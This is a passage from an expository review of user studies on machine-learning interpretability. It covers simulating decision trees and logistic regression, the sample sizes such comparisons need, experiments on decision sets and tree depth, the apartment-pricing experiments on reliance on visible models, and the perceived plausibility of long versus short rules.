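| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 20% | 499 (54%) | 7% | 337 (36%) | 15% |

The correction makes the advantage of trees look much larger. The raw simulation scores are 77% for trees and 64% for logistic regression, but about twice as many people seem to have been able to work out the tree. The correction also shows how hard the tasks were, since only about half of the participants could follow a tree, although all of them had finished high school and said they had tried. The correction is rough, however, because people who make arithmetic mistakes are not exactly guessing, and someone who drops every minus sign might even score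 below chance.

Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are locally interpretable but neural networks are not. A model is locally interpretable if people can follow it for one input and small changes to that input. They count a model as passing if people do better than chance on both tasks. This test is lenient, since logistic regression passed even though most participants got at least one of its two questions wrong. The neural network failed because participants' score on its "what if" question was not significantly above 50% after correction for 28 tests. The confidence interval ran from 49% to 59%, so this is weak evidence that nobody could do the task.

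The results also depend on how the team displayed the models, because participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the logistic regression as a page of arithmetic. The last step of the logistic regression worksheet was unnecessary, since the formula gives more than 0.5 whenever the total is positive. Participants might have scored better if they had only had to check whether the total was above zero. In the "what if" task, they saw their completed worksheets but had no blanks for redoing the sums, so anyone who had made a mistake the first time was reasoning from wrong numbers.

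### How many participants a comparison needs

The difference between logistic regression and the network on the simulation task, 64% against 60%, was not significant. This does not show that the two are equally easy to simulate, because detecting such a small difference takes a very large experiment. With two separate groups of people, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number needed in each group is

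$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2304 + 0.2400)}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting the difference between trees and logistic regression, 77% against 64%, takes only about 190 people per group. If the answers were independent, Slack and colleagues had roughly a 13% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points, given 930 answers per model and the correction for 28 tests.

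The test needs so many participants partly because it uses yes-or-no questions. People who can't work out the answer still guess correctly about half the time, which halves the difference between the groups. Accuracies of 64% and 60% correspond to 28% and 20% of people working out the answer. If nobody could guess the answer, accuracy would equal those shares, and about 440 people per group would be enough. The apartment-price experiments avoided most of this problem by asking for a prediction in dollars.

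Another way to reduce the number of participants needed is to show everyone all the models, as Slack and colleagues did. But they analyzed the results with Fisher's exact test, which treats the answers about two models as coming from different people. Someone who is good at arithmetic will tend to do well on both. A paired test, such as McNemar's, accounts for this by using only the answers of people who got one model right and the other wrong.

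Ignoring the pairing probably made the test too cautious. The finding about trees therefore still holds, but a paired test might have found a difference between logistic regression and the network. We can't check this from the totals in the table, because they don't show how many people were right about only one of the two models. If 30% of participants were, about 1,470 people answering about both models would be enough to detect a four-point difference, compared with 4,600 people in two separate groups.

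People who see several models also learn as they go, so Slack and colleagues randomized the order of the models. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, used a Latin square, in which every question appears equally often at each position. They also used paired tests throughout, which let them find fairly small effects with only 69 respondents.

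### Counting operations

To measure simplicity in any type of model, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to produce one output. In a tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has reached a leaf, and making the comparison. The leaf takes two more, so an input that reaches a leaf at depth $d$ needs $3d + 2$ operations.

In one example, two inputs to the same tree need different numbers of operations. The first reaches a leaf after five questions and needs 17, while the second goes ten questions deep and needs 32. The count therefore measures the work for one prediction rather than the size of the model. In logistic regression and neural networks, every input needs the same number of operations.

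As the team had predicted, people took longer to simulate a model and to answer the "what if" question when there were more operations. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations increased for trees, but there was no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because the operation counts varied less or because some participants never understood the worksheets.

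The operation count is therefore a reasonable guide to which paths through a tree people will find hard, but little evidence supports using it to compare a tree with a network. Logistic regression and the networks had no operation counts in common, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, but no other model needed that many. A tree would need a path of about 33 questions to reach that count. The count also gives comparing two numbers the same weight as multiplying −218 by 0.2, which most people find much harder.

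### Longer rules and new terms

Comparing different types of model doesn't show which kind of simplicity matters within a type. Lage and colleagues designed their six experiments to answer this for decision sets. They tested three kinds of complexity, each once with recipes and once with medicines, using decision sets of two to ten lines. They recruited 150 people for each experiment, of whom between 52 and 70 passed the screening.

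Lage and colleagues also tested the effect of introducing new concepts. Suppose several rules for lung cancer use the condition "has a respiratory illness and smokes". A designer can write it out each time, or add a line that defines such a patient as an "at-risk smoker" and then use that name. Lage and colleagues call the repeated condition a cognitive chunk, implicit when written out and explicit when named. They varied the number of chunks from one to five and tested both styles. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. An asterisk marks effects that were significant after correction for multiple tests.

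| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2* | 1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4* | 1.6 |
| One more cognitive chunk | 6.0* | 5.9* |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 13.0* | 7.9* |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Each new chunk slowed people down as much as five or six extra lines. Naming the chunks slowed people down further, although it shortened the rules that used them. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that readers can resolve a written-out condition in one long line, but have to look at a second line for the definition of a named one.

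Shortening rules by defining new terms may therefore make them slower to use. This is a particular risk when a model is trained to minimize its total length, since defining a new term can reduce the length while adding to the reader's work. It would be better to penalize each new definition separately, and more heavily than an extra line. The penalty for repeated conditions could be small. Lage and colleagues note that researchers have put a lot of effort into reducing the overlap between rules, but overlap hardly mattered in this experiment.

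This advice has limits. Each named chunk appeared only twice after its definition, so the name saved little space, but a term that appears in ten rules might be worth learning. The participants also had to look up every definition because the terms were new to them, whereas a doctor doesn't need to look up "hypertension". Lage and colleagues did not test whether familiar terms have the same effect.

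No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that people understand complicated decision sets as well as simple ones. Everyone in the analysis had already passed practice questions on the same tasks, and the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so people handled difficulty by taking longer. In a busy clinic, the same difficulty could well lead to mistakes, as it did in the pilot with time limits.

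People were quickest at simulating the model's output. They were slower and less accurate on counterfactual questions, probably because they had to work through the rules more than once. A test that includes only simulation will therefore make a model look easier to reason about than it is.

### The size of a tree and the length of a path

A large decision tree can take only a few steps to make a prediction, so Piltaver and colleagues tested whether people find the tree's size or the number of steps hard. They used 98 questions about trees that classified animals. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. The respondents were data-mining researchers, other computing staff and students, and 52 of the 69 completed every task.

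The main finding was about question depth, the team's term for the depth of the deepest leaf that someone has to reach to answer a question. When respondents classified an animal, greater question depth significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the deeper questions as harder in 16 of 18. Adding leaves elsewhere in the tree had a weaker effect, and none on easy questions. Neither affected accuracy, which was 97.6%. Accuracy may have been high partly because someone who reads that an animal gives milk can answer "mammal" without using the tree.

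When respondents rated how comprehensible each whole tree was, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with its depth. This result comes from just 11 small trees, but it suggests that people judge a tree by its overall size, even though their speed in using it depends mostly on the path they follow through it. A researcher who collected only ratings would conclude that the number of leaves is what matters.

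The number of leaves mattered more when the task required the whole tree. In the hardest task, respondents had to scan many branches to find an unusual property of some class of animal, such as flightlessness in birds. Accuracy fell to 73%. People with a doctorate in data mining got 89% right and students 64%, although the two groups had been equally good at checking whether a tree agreed with a statement. An easy simulation test can therefore miss differences between users that appear when they try to learn something from a model.

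If users mostly need single predictions, a designer should put the most common cases near the top of the tree. Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure for this:

$$c = \sum_{l} w_l\, d_l$$

where $d_l$ is the depth of leaf $l$ and $w_l$ is a weight. If the weight is the share of cases that end at that leaf, $c$ is the average number of questions per case. For example, a balanced tree with eight leaves always takes three questions. A lopsided tree with eight leaves can be seven questions deep, but if half of the remaining cases leave at each question, the average is slightly under two. A limit on depth would reject the second tree, which is quicker to use for most cases.

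Layout affected ratings about as much as size did. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.9, and a diagram to the same tree in indented text by 2.3. They preferred real names to meaningless labels by 1.5. These ratings are opinions rather than test scores, but they suggest that comparing two models in different displays can be misleading.

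### Rules, tables and weights

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared these formats using business students who had no experience with any of them. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with an answer for each, and in the kind that did well, exactly one entry applies to any case. Piltaver and colleagues report that this experiment, like their own, found larger models harder to understand.

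A model's format can matter more than its size. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on two models of diabetes risk, a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. The students were more accurate with the tree overall. The largest reported gap was on a question about the list that required them to notice that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. On that question, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

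The likely reason is that each line of a rule list depends on the lines before it, which is why Lakkaraju and colleagues avoided rule lists. In a tree, the path shows which conditions already hold. The comparison is imperfect because Bastani and colleagues had to adapt each question to the model, so the two versions may have differed in difficulty. Still, a third of the participants misread a short list of if-then-else statements, even though they knew how to program. Counting parts would have ranked the list as simpler than the tree.

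Experiments comparing rules with weights have produced conflicting results. Slack and colleagues found a large advantage for trees over logistic regression, but Rawshan and colleagues list other studies in which weights did better or there was no difference. Their own experiment suggests that which works better depends on the data and on whether people can see the explanation when they need it.

The researchers trained one neural network to judge wines and another to classify mushrooms, each from six inputs. Participants learned to predict a network's output with the help of a small decision tree, a table of weights or a mixture of the two. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others. The researchers chose inputs for which the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed it perfectly would score 90%.

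When participants could see the explanation, those with the mushroom tree were 79% accurate and those with the mushroom weights were 66% accurate. When the explanation was hidden, participants who had learned the wine weights were 72% accurate, compared with 64% for those who had learned the wine tree. The team thinks weights suited the wine data better because those data are closer to linear than the mushroom data. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree.

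Hiding the tree lowered people's scores by 11 to 15 percentage points, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. Interviews with 24 students suggest why. Many students using weights never did the multiplication. They remembered which inputs pushed the answer in which direction, and that was often enough. Students using trees had to recall the right question and cutoff at every step, and one mistake could send them down the wrong branch. A tree may therefore suit someone who can look at a printed copy, while weights may be better for someone who has to work from memory.

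The experiment also varied complexity, comparing trees of depth 2 with trees of depth 3, and models with three weights with models with six. Complexity had no significant effect. This suggests that cutting a tree from three levels to two may gain very little, but the range tested was too narrow to show that size is unimportant.

Participants did much worse when they had to change one input so that the network would give a different answer. On the wine data, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with trees. Those using trees failed partly because the cutoffs were in the wrong place, so moving an input just past one often left the network's answer unchanged. Bastani and colleagues checked for a similar problem, since their tree and rule list also approximated a larger model. On four of their diabetes questions, the tree's answers matched the original model's behaviour in all four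 cases and the rule list's in three. When a simple model is used to explain a complex one, experimenters should mark answers against both, so they can tell whether a mistake came from misreading the explanation or from an error in the explanation itself.

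## Testing whether a simple, visible model improves decisions

People who can predict what a model will do may still not know when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a simple model with visible workings helps people make better decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

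### Separating the presentation from the model

Each participant saw one of four versions of the model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and the screen either showed its weights or hid them. Here, "simple" means few inputs, and "visible" means the weights are shown.

The team built the two-input and eight-input models to give nearly the same predictions. Otherwise, people might have followed one model more closely just because its prices looked more sensible. The team fitted the two-input model first, copied its constant and both weights into the larger model, and then fitted the other six weights. The models explain 82% of the variation in prices. The team also rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used apartments for which the rounded predictions agreed. For example, the models predicted $1,170,000 and $1,166,040 for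 a two-bedroom apartment with one bathroom and 1,080 square feet, so everyone saw $1.2 million.

All participants could see all eight facts about each apartment, even if their model used only two. The team randomly assigned participants to versions, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from how the team presented the model. However, this design can't show how people would do with a complex model that is more accurate than the simple one.

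In the original experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices, then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. A separate group estimated prices without a model.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it overprices small apartments with several bathrooms. One had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model valued it at $1,190,000. The eight-input model's price rounded to $1.1 million, so this apartment was the exception to the matching. The team invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million.

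### Simulation error, deviation and weight of advice

The team used three main measures. Let $m$ be the model's prediction, $s$ the participant's guess at that prediction, $u_1$ the participant's estimate of the selling price before seeing the prediction, and $u_2$ their final estimate.

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - s| \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_2| \qquad \text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

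Suppose someone first estimates that an apartment sold for $800,000 and guesses that the model will predict $1.1 million. The model predicts $1.2 million, and they settle on a final estimate of $1 million. Their simulation error is $100,000 and their deviation is $200,000. They moved $200,000 of the $400,000 between their first estimate and the model's prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5.

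Deviation can't distinguish this person from someone who initially estimated $1 million and ignored the model. Both end up $200,000 from the prediction, but the second person's weight of advice is 0. To calculate weight of advice, an experimenter has to collect an estimate before showing the prediction, which the team did only in their third experiment.

None of these measures shows whether following the model was a good idea. The two-bedroom apartment with a predicted price of $1.2 million had sold for $1.25 million, so raising an estimate from $800,000 to $1 million would have cut the person's error from $450,000 to $250,000. For the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which had the same rounded prediction from the two-input model, the same change would have increased the error from $151,000 to $351,000. The team therefore analysed ordinary and unusual apartments separately, because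 staying close to the model was usually wise for the ordinary ones but meant missing a mistake on the unusual ones.

Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and it can become very large when the two are close. The formula also ignores direction. Someone who starts at $1.1 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and drops to $900,000 gets a weight of 2, despite moving away from the prediction. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, kept the sign, which would make the weight −2. They also dropped cases in which the first estimate was within 15 points of the prediction on a 100-point scale, although they had registered a cutoff of 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes gaps below five units and changes ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, so a weight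 of −2 would count as 0. These differences make averages hard to compare across experiments, and experimenters should fix their rules in advance.

When people give their first estimates also matters. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for a first estimate of each apartment's price just before showing the model's prediction. People with the visible two-input model soon gave first estimates closer to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the model's weights. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports a similar effect among people who constantly saw an algorithm's advice. Such learning may be a real benefit of a simple model, but it makes weight of advice a misleading measure, because people who have already absorbed the advice have less far to move. In the full experiment, the team collected all twelve first estimates before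 introducing the model.

### What the four experiments found

The second experiment repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The third measured weight of advice. The fourth did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction, and it showed half of them a warning about unusual apartments. In the table, these are the replication, the advice experiment and the warning experiment. A low $p$ means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

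| | Original | Replication | Advice | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 1,250 | 750 | 999 | 800 |
| Was the visible two-input model easier to predict than the other versions? | Yes (t = −12.06, p < 0.001) | Yes (t = −10.41, p < 0.001) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Did people follow it more closely than the hidden eight-input model on ordinary apartments? | No (t = 0.67, p = 0.50) | No (t = 0.49, p = 0.63) | No (weight of advice: t = 1.27, p = 0.21) | Not tested |
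| Did people with visible weights correct the three-bathroom price less? | Yes (F = 8.81, p = 0.003) | Yes (t = −4.16, p < 0.001) | No difference (t = −0.19, p = 0.85) | Yes without the warning (t = −3.65, p < 0.001); no difference with it (p = 0.996) |

The team registered hypotheses on all three questions in advance. For the unusual apartments, they at first predicted only that the groups would differ, because someone who understands a model might catch its mistakes or might trust it more. After seeing the original result, they predicted the direction of the difference in the replication.

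In the original experiment, people predicted the model most accurately when it had two inputs and visible weights. Average simulation errors differed by up to $129,000 between groups. In simulation tests of other model types, people also did best when they had little arithmetic to do. But visible weights helped only when there were few of them, and people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model than people who saw none.

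The planned test of how closely people followed the model compared the visible two-input model with the hidden eight-input one, so it could not separate the effect of visibility from that of the number of inputs. An analysis in the appendix does separate them. In the advice experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups with visible weights and as low as 0.55 with hidden weights, and the overall effect of visibility was significant (F = 10.47, p = 0.001). In the original experiment, visibility had the opposite effect on ordinary apartments, where people who saw the weights stayed slightly further from the model (F = 5.83, p = 0.016). The team had not registered hypotheses about either effect. Together, the results suggest that visible weights can change how closely people follow a model, but not in a consistent direction.

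Neither simplicity nor visibility made much difference to people's accuracy on ordinary apartments. In the original experiment, the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups with a model was about $16,000, or 1% of the average price. Having a model mattered much more, and every group with a model did better than the group without one. But they still did worse than the model itself, so on average people would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

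On the three-bathroom apartment, people with the visible two-input model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's mistaken price of $1.5 million. Showing the weights did fairly little harm, though. The published variances imply that people with visible weights were about $37,000 closer to the model's price than people with hidden weights. In the replication, the gap was about $6,700 on a price of $150,000, which is nearly twice as large in proportion. In both experiments, people without a model gave lower prices than any group with one.

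The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is harder to interpret. In the original experiment, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that people with visible weights were much further from the real price (F = 31.98, p < 0.001). For any estimate between the real price and the model's price, these two distances add up to a fixed amount, so a difference in one should appear in the other. Both results can be right only if many estimates fell outside that range. The data and code are public, so anyone can check whether they did. Until someone does, the three-bathroom apartment provides better evidence.

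### Does information overload explain the missed mistakes?

The team suspected that a screen full of numbers overloads people with information and draws their attention away from the apartment, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. They proposed this after the advice experiment, in which visible weights did no harm. Participants in that experiment had already estimated every price without a model, which may have made them look closely at each apartment.

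They also suggested a second possible cause, anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the original experiment and the replication, people gave their final estimate while their own guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. People with the visible two-input model had usually guessed its prediction well, so they were looking at a price that was far too high. People with hidden weights had often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they were looking at a lower one. In the advice experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate instead.

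Some of the data support the overload explanation. In both the original experiment and the replication, people who saw eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, followed it least on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors. But the team ran these comparisons after inspecting the results, and other explanations are possible. Eight multiplications are hard to do in one's head, and the negative weight on total rooms may have made the model look wrong.

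The results for the three-bathroom apartment suggest that overload isn't the whole explanation. In both the original experiment and the replication, the group that saw only two weights had the average estimate closest to the mistaken price. If too many numbers had caused people to miss the mistake, the group that saw eight weights should have missed it most often. Anchoring explains the result better, since the two-weight group was also the best at predicting the model's output.

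The planned test was the warning experiment, which used only the two-input model and no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, so they could not anchor on that guess. When an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of the participants saw a red message asking them to take this into account. Without the message, participants who could see the model's weights still corrected its mistakes less than those who couldn't, both on the earlier three-bathroom apartment and on a new 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms. Anchoring on their own guess therefore can't be the only cause. With the message, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant on either apartment.

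That doesn't quite show that the message removed the harm. The effect of visibility can be significant without the message and not significant with it, even if the two effects don't differ significantly. The team did not report a direct test of the difference, but their statistics allow a rough one. If the comparisons with and without the message are about equally precise, the change in the effect of visibility has a $p$ of about 0.01 for the 726-square-foot apartment and 0.19 for the 350-square-foot one. The message probably helped on the first apartment, but the evidence on the second is weak.

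Even on the first apartment, the result supports an explanation based on attention more than it supports overload in particular. Two weights and a constant are about the least one can show of a linear model, so "overwhelming" is an odd description of them. Perhaps the price looked justified because people could see where each dollar came from. A message telling them to consider the odd layout would counter that effect too. Separating these explanations would require data on where people looked or what they were thinking, and the team recorded neither.

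The exact cause may matter less to a designer than the remedies. The team suggests warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first and hiding the weights until they want to see them. These experiments give some support to the first two, although the advice experiment also differed from the original and the replication in its training and in not asking participants to guess the model's prediction. The warning would also work less well in practice, because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a real system would have to detect them and would sometimes miss one or raise a false alarm.

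These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, in which readable rules exposed a dangerous pattern, because the experts there were inspecting the model before anyone used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also inspected their model when they designed the unusual apartments, and they could see from the weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Their participants, however, were judging one apartment after another. A company could therefore show the weights to the people who audit a model and hide them from the people who use it every day.

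### How far the results apply

All the participants were laypeople doing one task. The team paid them a fixed amount, between $1.00 and $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for catching a mistake. An experienced estate agent might notice a third bathroom immediately, whatever else was on the screen.

The model was linear in every condition. When its weights were hidden, it was a black box to participants, who had no reason to think it was simple. No condition showed participants a decision tree or rule list. A tree displays only a few questions for any one case, so it might distract people less than a weighted sum does, or it might make an odd combination of inputs just as hard to notice.

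The evidence about how people respond to the model's mistakes comes from only three unusual apartments. The first three experiments used the same two, and the warning experiment used one of those and a new one. The model overpriced all three because of their extra bathrooms. The two apartments with three bathrooms were invented, so they had no real price, and the team could measure only how far people's guesses were from the model's price. In the original experiment and the replication, they counted distance in either direction, so someone who guessed $1.7 million for an apartment that the model priced at $1.5 million would have counted as correcting it. They fixed this in the warning experiment by distinguishing guesses above the model's price from guesses below it.

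Participants could see six facts that the two-input model ignored, and nobody told them that using those facts would barely improve its accuracy. Some people may have distrusted the model for this reason and followed it less, which could have cancelled out a benefit of simplicity.

### Later experiments on reliance

Later researchers tested other models and tasks, and several paid participants for accuracy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked whether showing people how a model works reduces algorithm aversion, which is people's reluctance to use algorithms even when the algorithms predict better than they do. The 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from six inputs, such as temperature and time of day, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. An additive model with an average error of about 80 bikes was available to help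 them. Half of the participants saw the model's curves before they started, and the other half were shown nothing about how it worked.

The team also varied how much control people had. One group could not change the model's predictions, another could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change them freely. People in the first two groups chose once, before making their 20 predictions, whether to use the model.

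| Condition | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Visible curves | 63.9% |
| Hidden curves | 60.2% |
| Could adjust by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% |
| Could not adjust | 51.1% |

The effect of control was significant (p = 0.003) and the effect of visibility was not (p = 0.72). The visibility result agrees with the planned comparisons in the apartment experiments, where people followed a simple, visible model no more closely than a complex, hidden one. But Bohlen and colleagues' experiment was too small to show that visibility makes no difference. Only 180 people faced the choice, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −11 to +18 percentage points, which includes a ten-point increase that would interest most companies.

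The results on accuracy are mixed. People who saw the curves had an average error of 109 bikes, compared with 116 for people who did not, and they did better at every level of control. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that confirming an effect this small would take about 1,300 participants. In the apartment experiments, people who saw eight weights did slightly worse than everyone else. If both effects are real, the timing of the display may explain the difference. Bohlen and colleagues showed the curves before the task, when people could learn from them how rentals depend on the weather without being distracted from a particular prediction, while the apartment weights stayed on the screen. The bike experiment also had no deliberately unusual cases, so it does not test whether seeing how a model works makes people miss large mistakes.

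Ahn and colleagues ran two experiments in which 1,511 people predicted whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. The model was an ensemble of trees, and some participants saw bar charts showing which inputs mattered, either overall or for the couple in question. These charts are post-hoc explanations of a black box, so the experiments don't directly test simple models. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the charts did not reliably increase weight of advice, since only one of the four comparisons was significant. All four were positive, though, and averaging the two experiments gives an increase of about 0.13 standard deviations for each type of chart. An increase that large would be unlikely if the charts had no effect (p is about 0.02 for one type and 0.01 for the other). These averages are calculated from the published intervals, and Ahn and colleagues warn that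 the effect depends on which cases one excludes.

The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy. Telling people the real outcome after each prediction increased weight of advice about twice as much as the charts did, but it also made people more erratic. The share of estimates that went beyond the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. This feedback significantly improved accuracy in only one of the two experiments. So a higher average weight of advice is a poor goal in itself.

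Experimenters can learn more by separating the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study by Bansal and colleagues, with over 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice even when it was wrong, and did not make their final decisions more accurate. The result resembles the harm on the three-bathroom apartment, although participants saw explanations of individual recommendations, not the weights of a simple model.

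*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result from an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations, and separate advice from each type of data, made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right, but did not detectably change how often they overruled it when it was wrong. With both features, people followed good advice or rejected bad advice in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% with neither. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, so, as with the ordinary apartments, people lost more by overruling good advice than they gained by catching mistakes.

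A workplace study conflicts more directly with the idea that people prefer models they can understand. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied staff at a large fashion company. Brown reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management that the staff were more likely to accept advice from a model they could not interpret than from one they could. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no such preference when people judged the same predictions from a human expert, a hidden model and a visible model. Experienced staff may react differently from online workers, but the workplace study compared two separate models, so the staff could have been responding to either the presentation or the advice itself.

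## Testing whether people accept short explanations

Someone can fully understand a model and still not accept it. For example, a model that gives every case the same answer is easy to apply, but few people would find it convincing. Several researchers have asked people whether they find short explanations more convincing than long ones.

### Three aspects of interpretability

Fürnkranz and colleagues divide interpretability into three aspects: whether a user can understand the model well enough to apply it (syntactic), whether the model agrees with what the user already knows (epistemic), and whether it serves the user's purpose (pragmatic).

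Weather forecasts can illustrate epistemic and pragmatic interpretability. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but it conflicts with what people know about weather, so its epistemic interpretability is low. A model that predicts that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is also easy to apply, and it agrees with experience. But it won't satisfy someone who wants to know the reason for a forecast, so its pragmatic interpretability is low.

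For each aspect, they define a quantity for comparing two models.

| Aspect | Quantity | Model A has more of it than model B if |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Comprehensibility | People make fewer mistakes when they apply A to new cases |
| Epistemic | Justifiability | A violates fewer constraints that come from the user's prior knowledge |
| Pragmatic | Plausibility | A user is more likely to accept A |

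Simulation tests measure comprehensibility. To measure justifiability, a researcher can list constraints in advance and count how many each model breaks. For instance, a bank might require that a higher income never raises an applicant's predicted risk. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) proposed assessing models on accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability, and tried out a justifiability metric on credit scoring. Doctors could recognize the asthma rule in the pneumonia project as a mistake because it was comprehensible but not justifiable.

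Plausibility is a matter of opinion, so researchers have to ask people about it. Two rules can be equally easy to apply, and equally consistent with what people know, but differ in plausibility. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people gave high ratings to a rule that cities with many events have a high quality of living. They gave low ratings to a rule that based the same prediction on the number of records made in the city and the number of companies there.

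### An experiment on the length of rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that longer rules can be more convincing. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a description that adds tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a much better picture of one. They show two rule lists that each identify all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in a dataset without flagging any edible ones. One has 11 rules with 13 conditions, and its first rule is that mushrooms with a foul smell are poisonous. The other has 7 rules with 35 conditions, and its first rule has five, including a white veil and closely spaced gills.

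The researchers ran five experiments in which 390 online workers gave nearly 3,000 judgments, at seven cents each. The rules they judged were about traffic accidents in different countries, the quality of living in cities, film ratings, and whether mushrooms are poisonous. The researchers chose these subjects because participants would understand the rules but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true.

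The team used two algorithms to build pairs of rules. The first searched for combinations of up to five conditions that predicted an outcome, and the team paired two of these rules if both correctly classified at least one of the same cases. The second started from a single example and built two rules from it, one with a standard scoring formula and one with a modified formula that tends to produce longer rules. The team then selected pairs in which a short and a long rule covered about the same number of cases, so that the long rule had no obvious advantage in the data.

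In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a stalk that is smooth above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. To screen out careless participants, the team included pairs whose rules had the same conditions in a different order, so the right answer was "no preference".

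The table shows how preference varied with length in the first experiment. Kendall's τ is a correlation from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people preferred longer rules.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Kendall's τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | <0.001 |

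People did not prefer short rules on any of the four topics. The results for traffic accidents and films are precise enough to rule out a strong preference, but not a slight one.

The evidence that people prefer long rules is weaker than it appears from the $p$-values. The analysis treated every judgment as independent, but the 250 judgments about mushrooms came from 84 people and covered only ten pairs of rules. If two or three of the long rules happened to include something that sounded important, that alone could produce a large correlation. It would take many more pairs to show that length itself makes rules about mushrooms more convincing.

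### Why a longer rule might be more convincing

One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known demonstration, by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

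Some people may make this mistake because they misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, "and colleagues" adds guests. A reader who interprets a rule in the same way will think each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it can only reduce the number. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra screening questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true at once. To pass, participants had to notice this and prefer the other rule.

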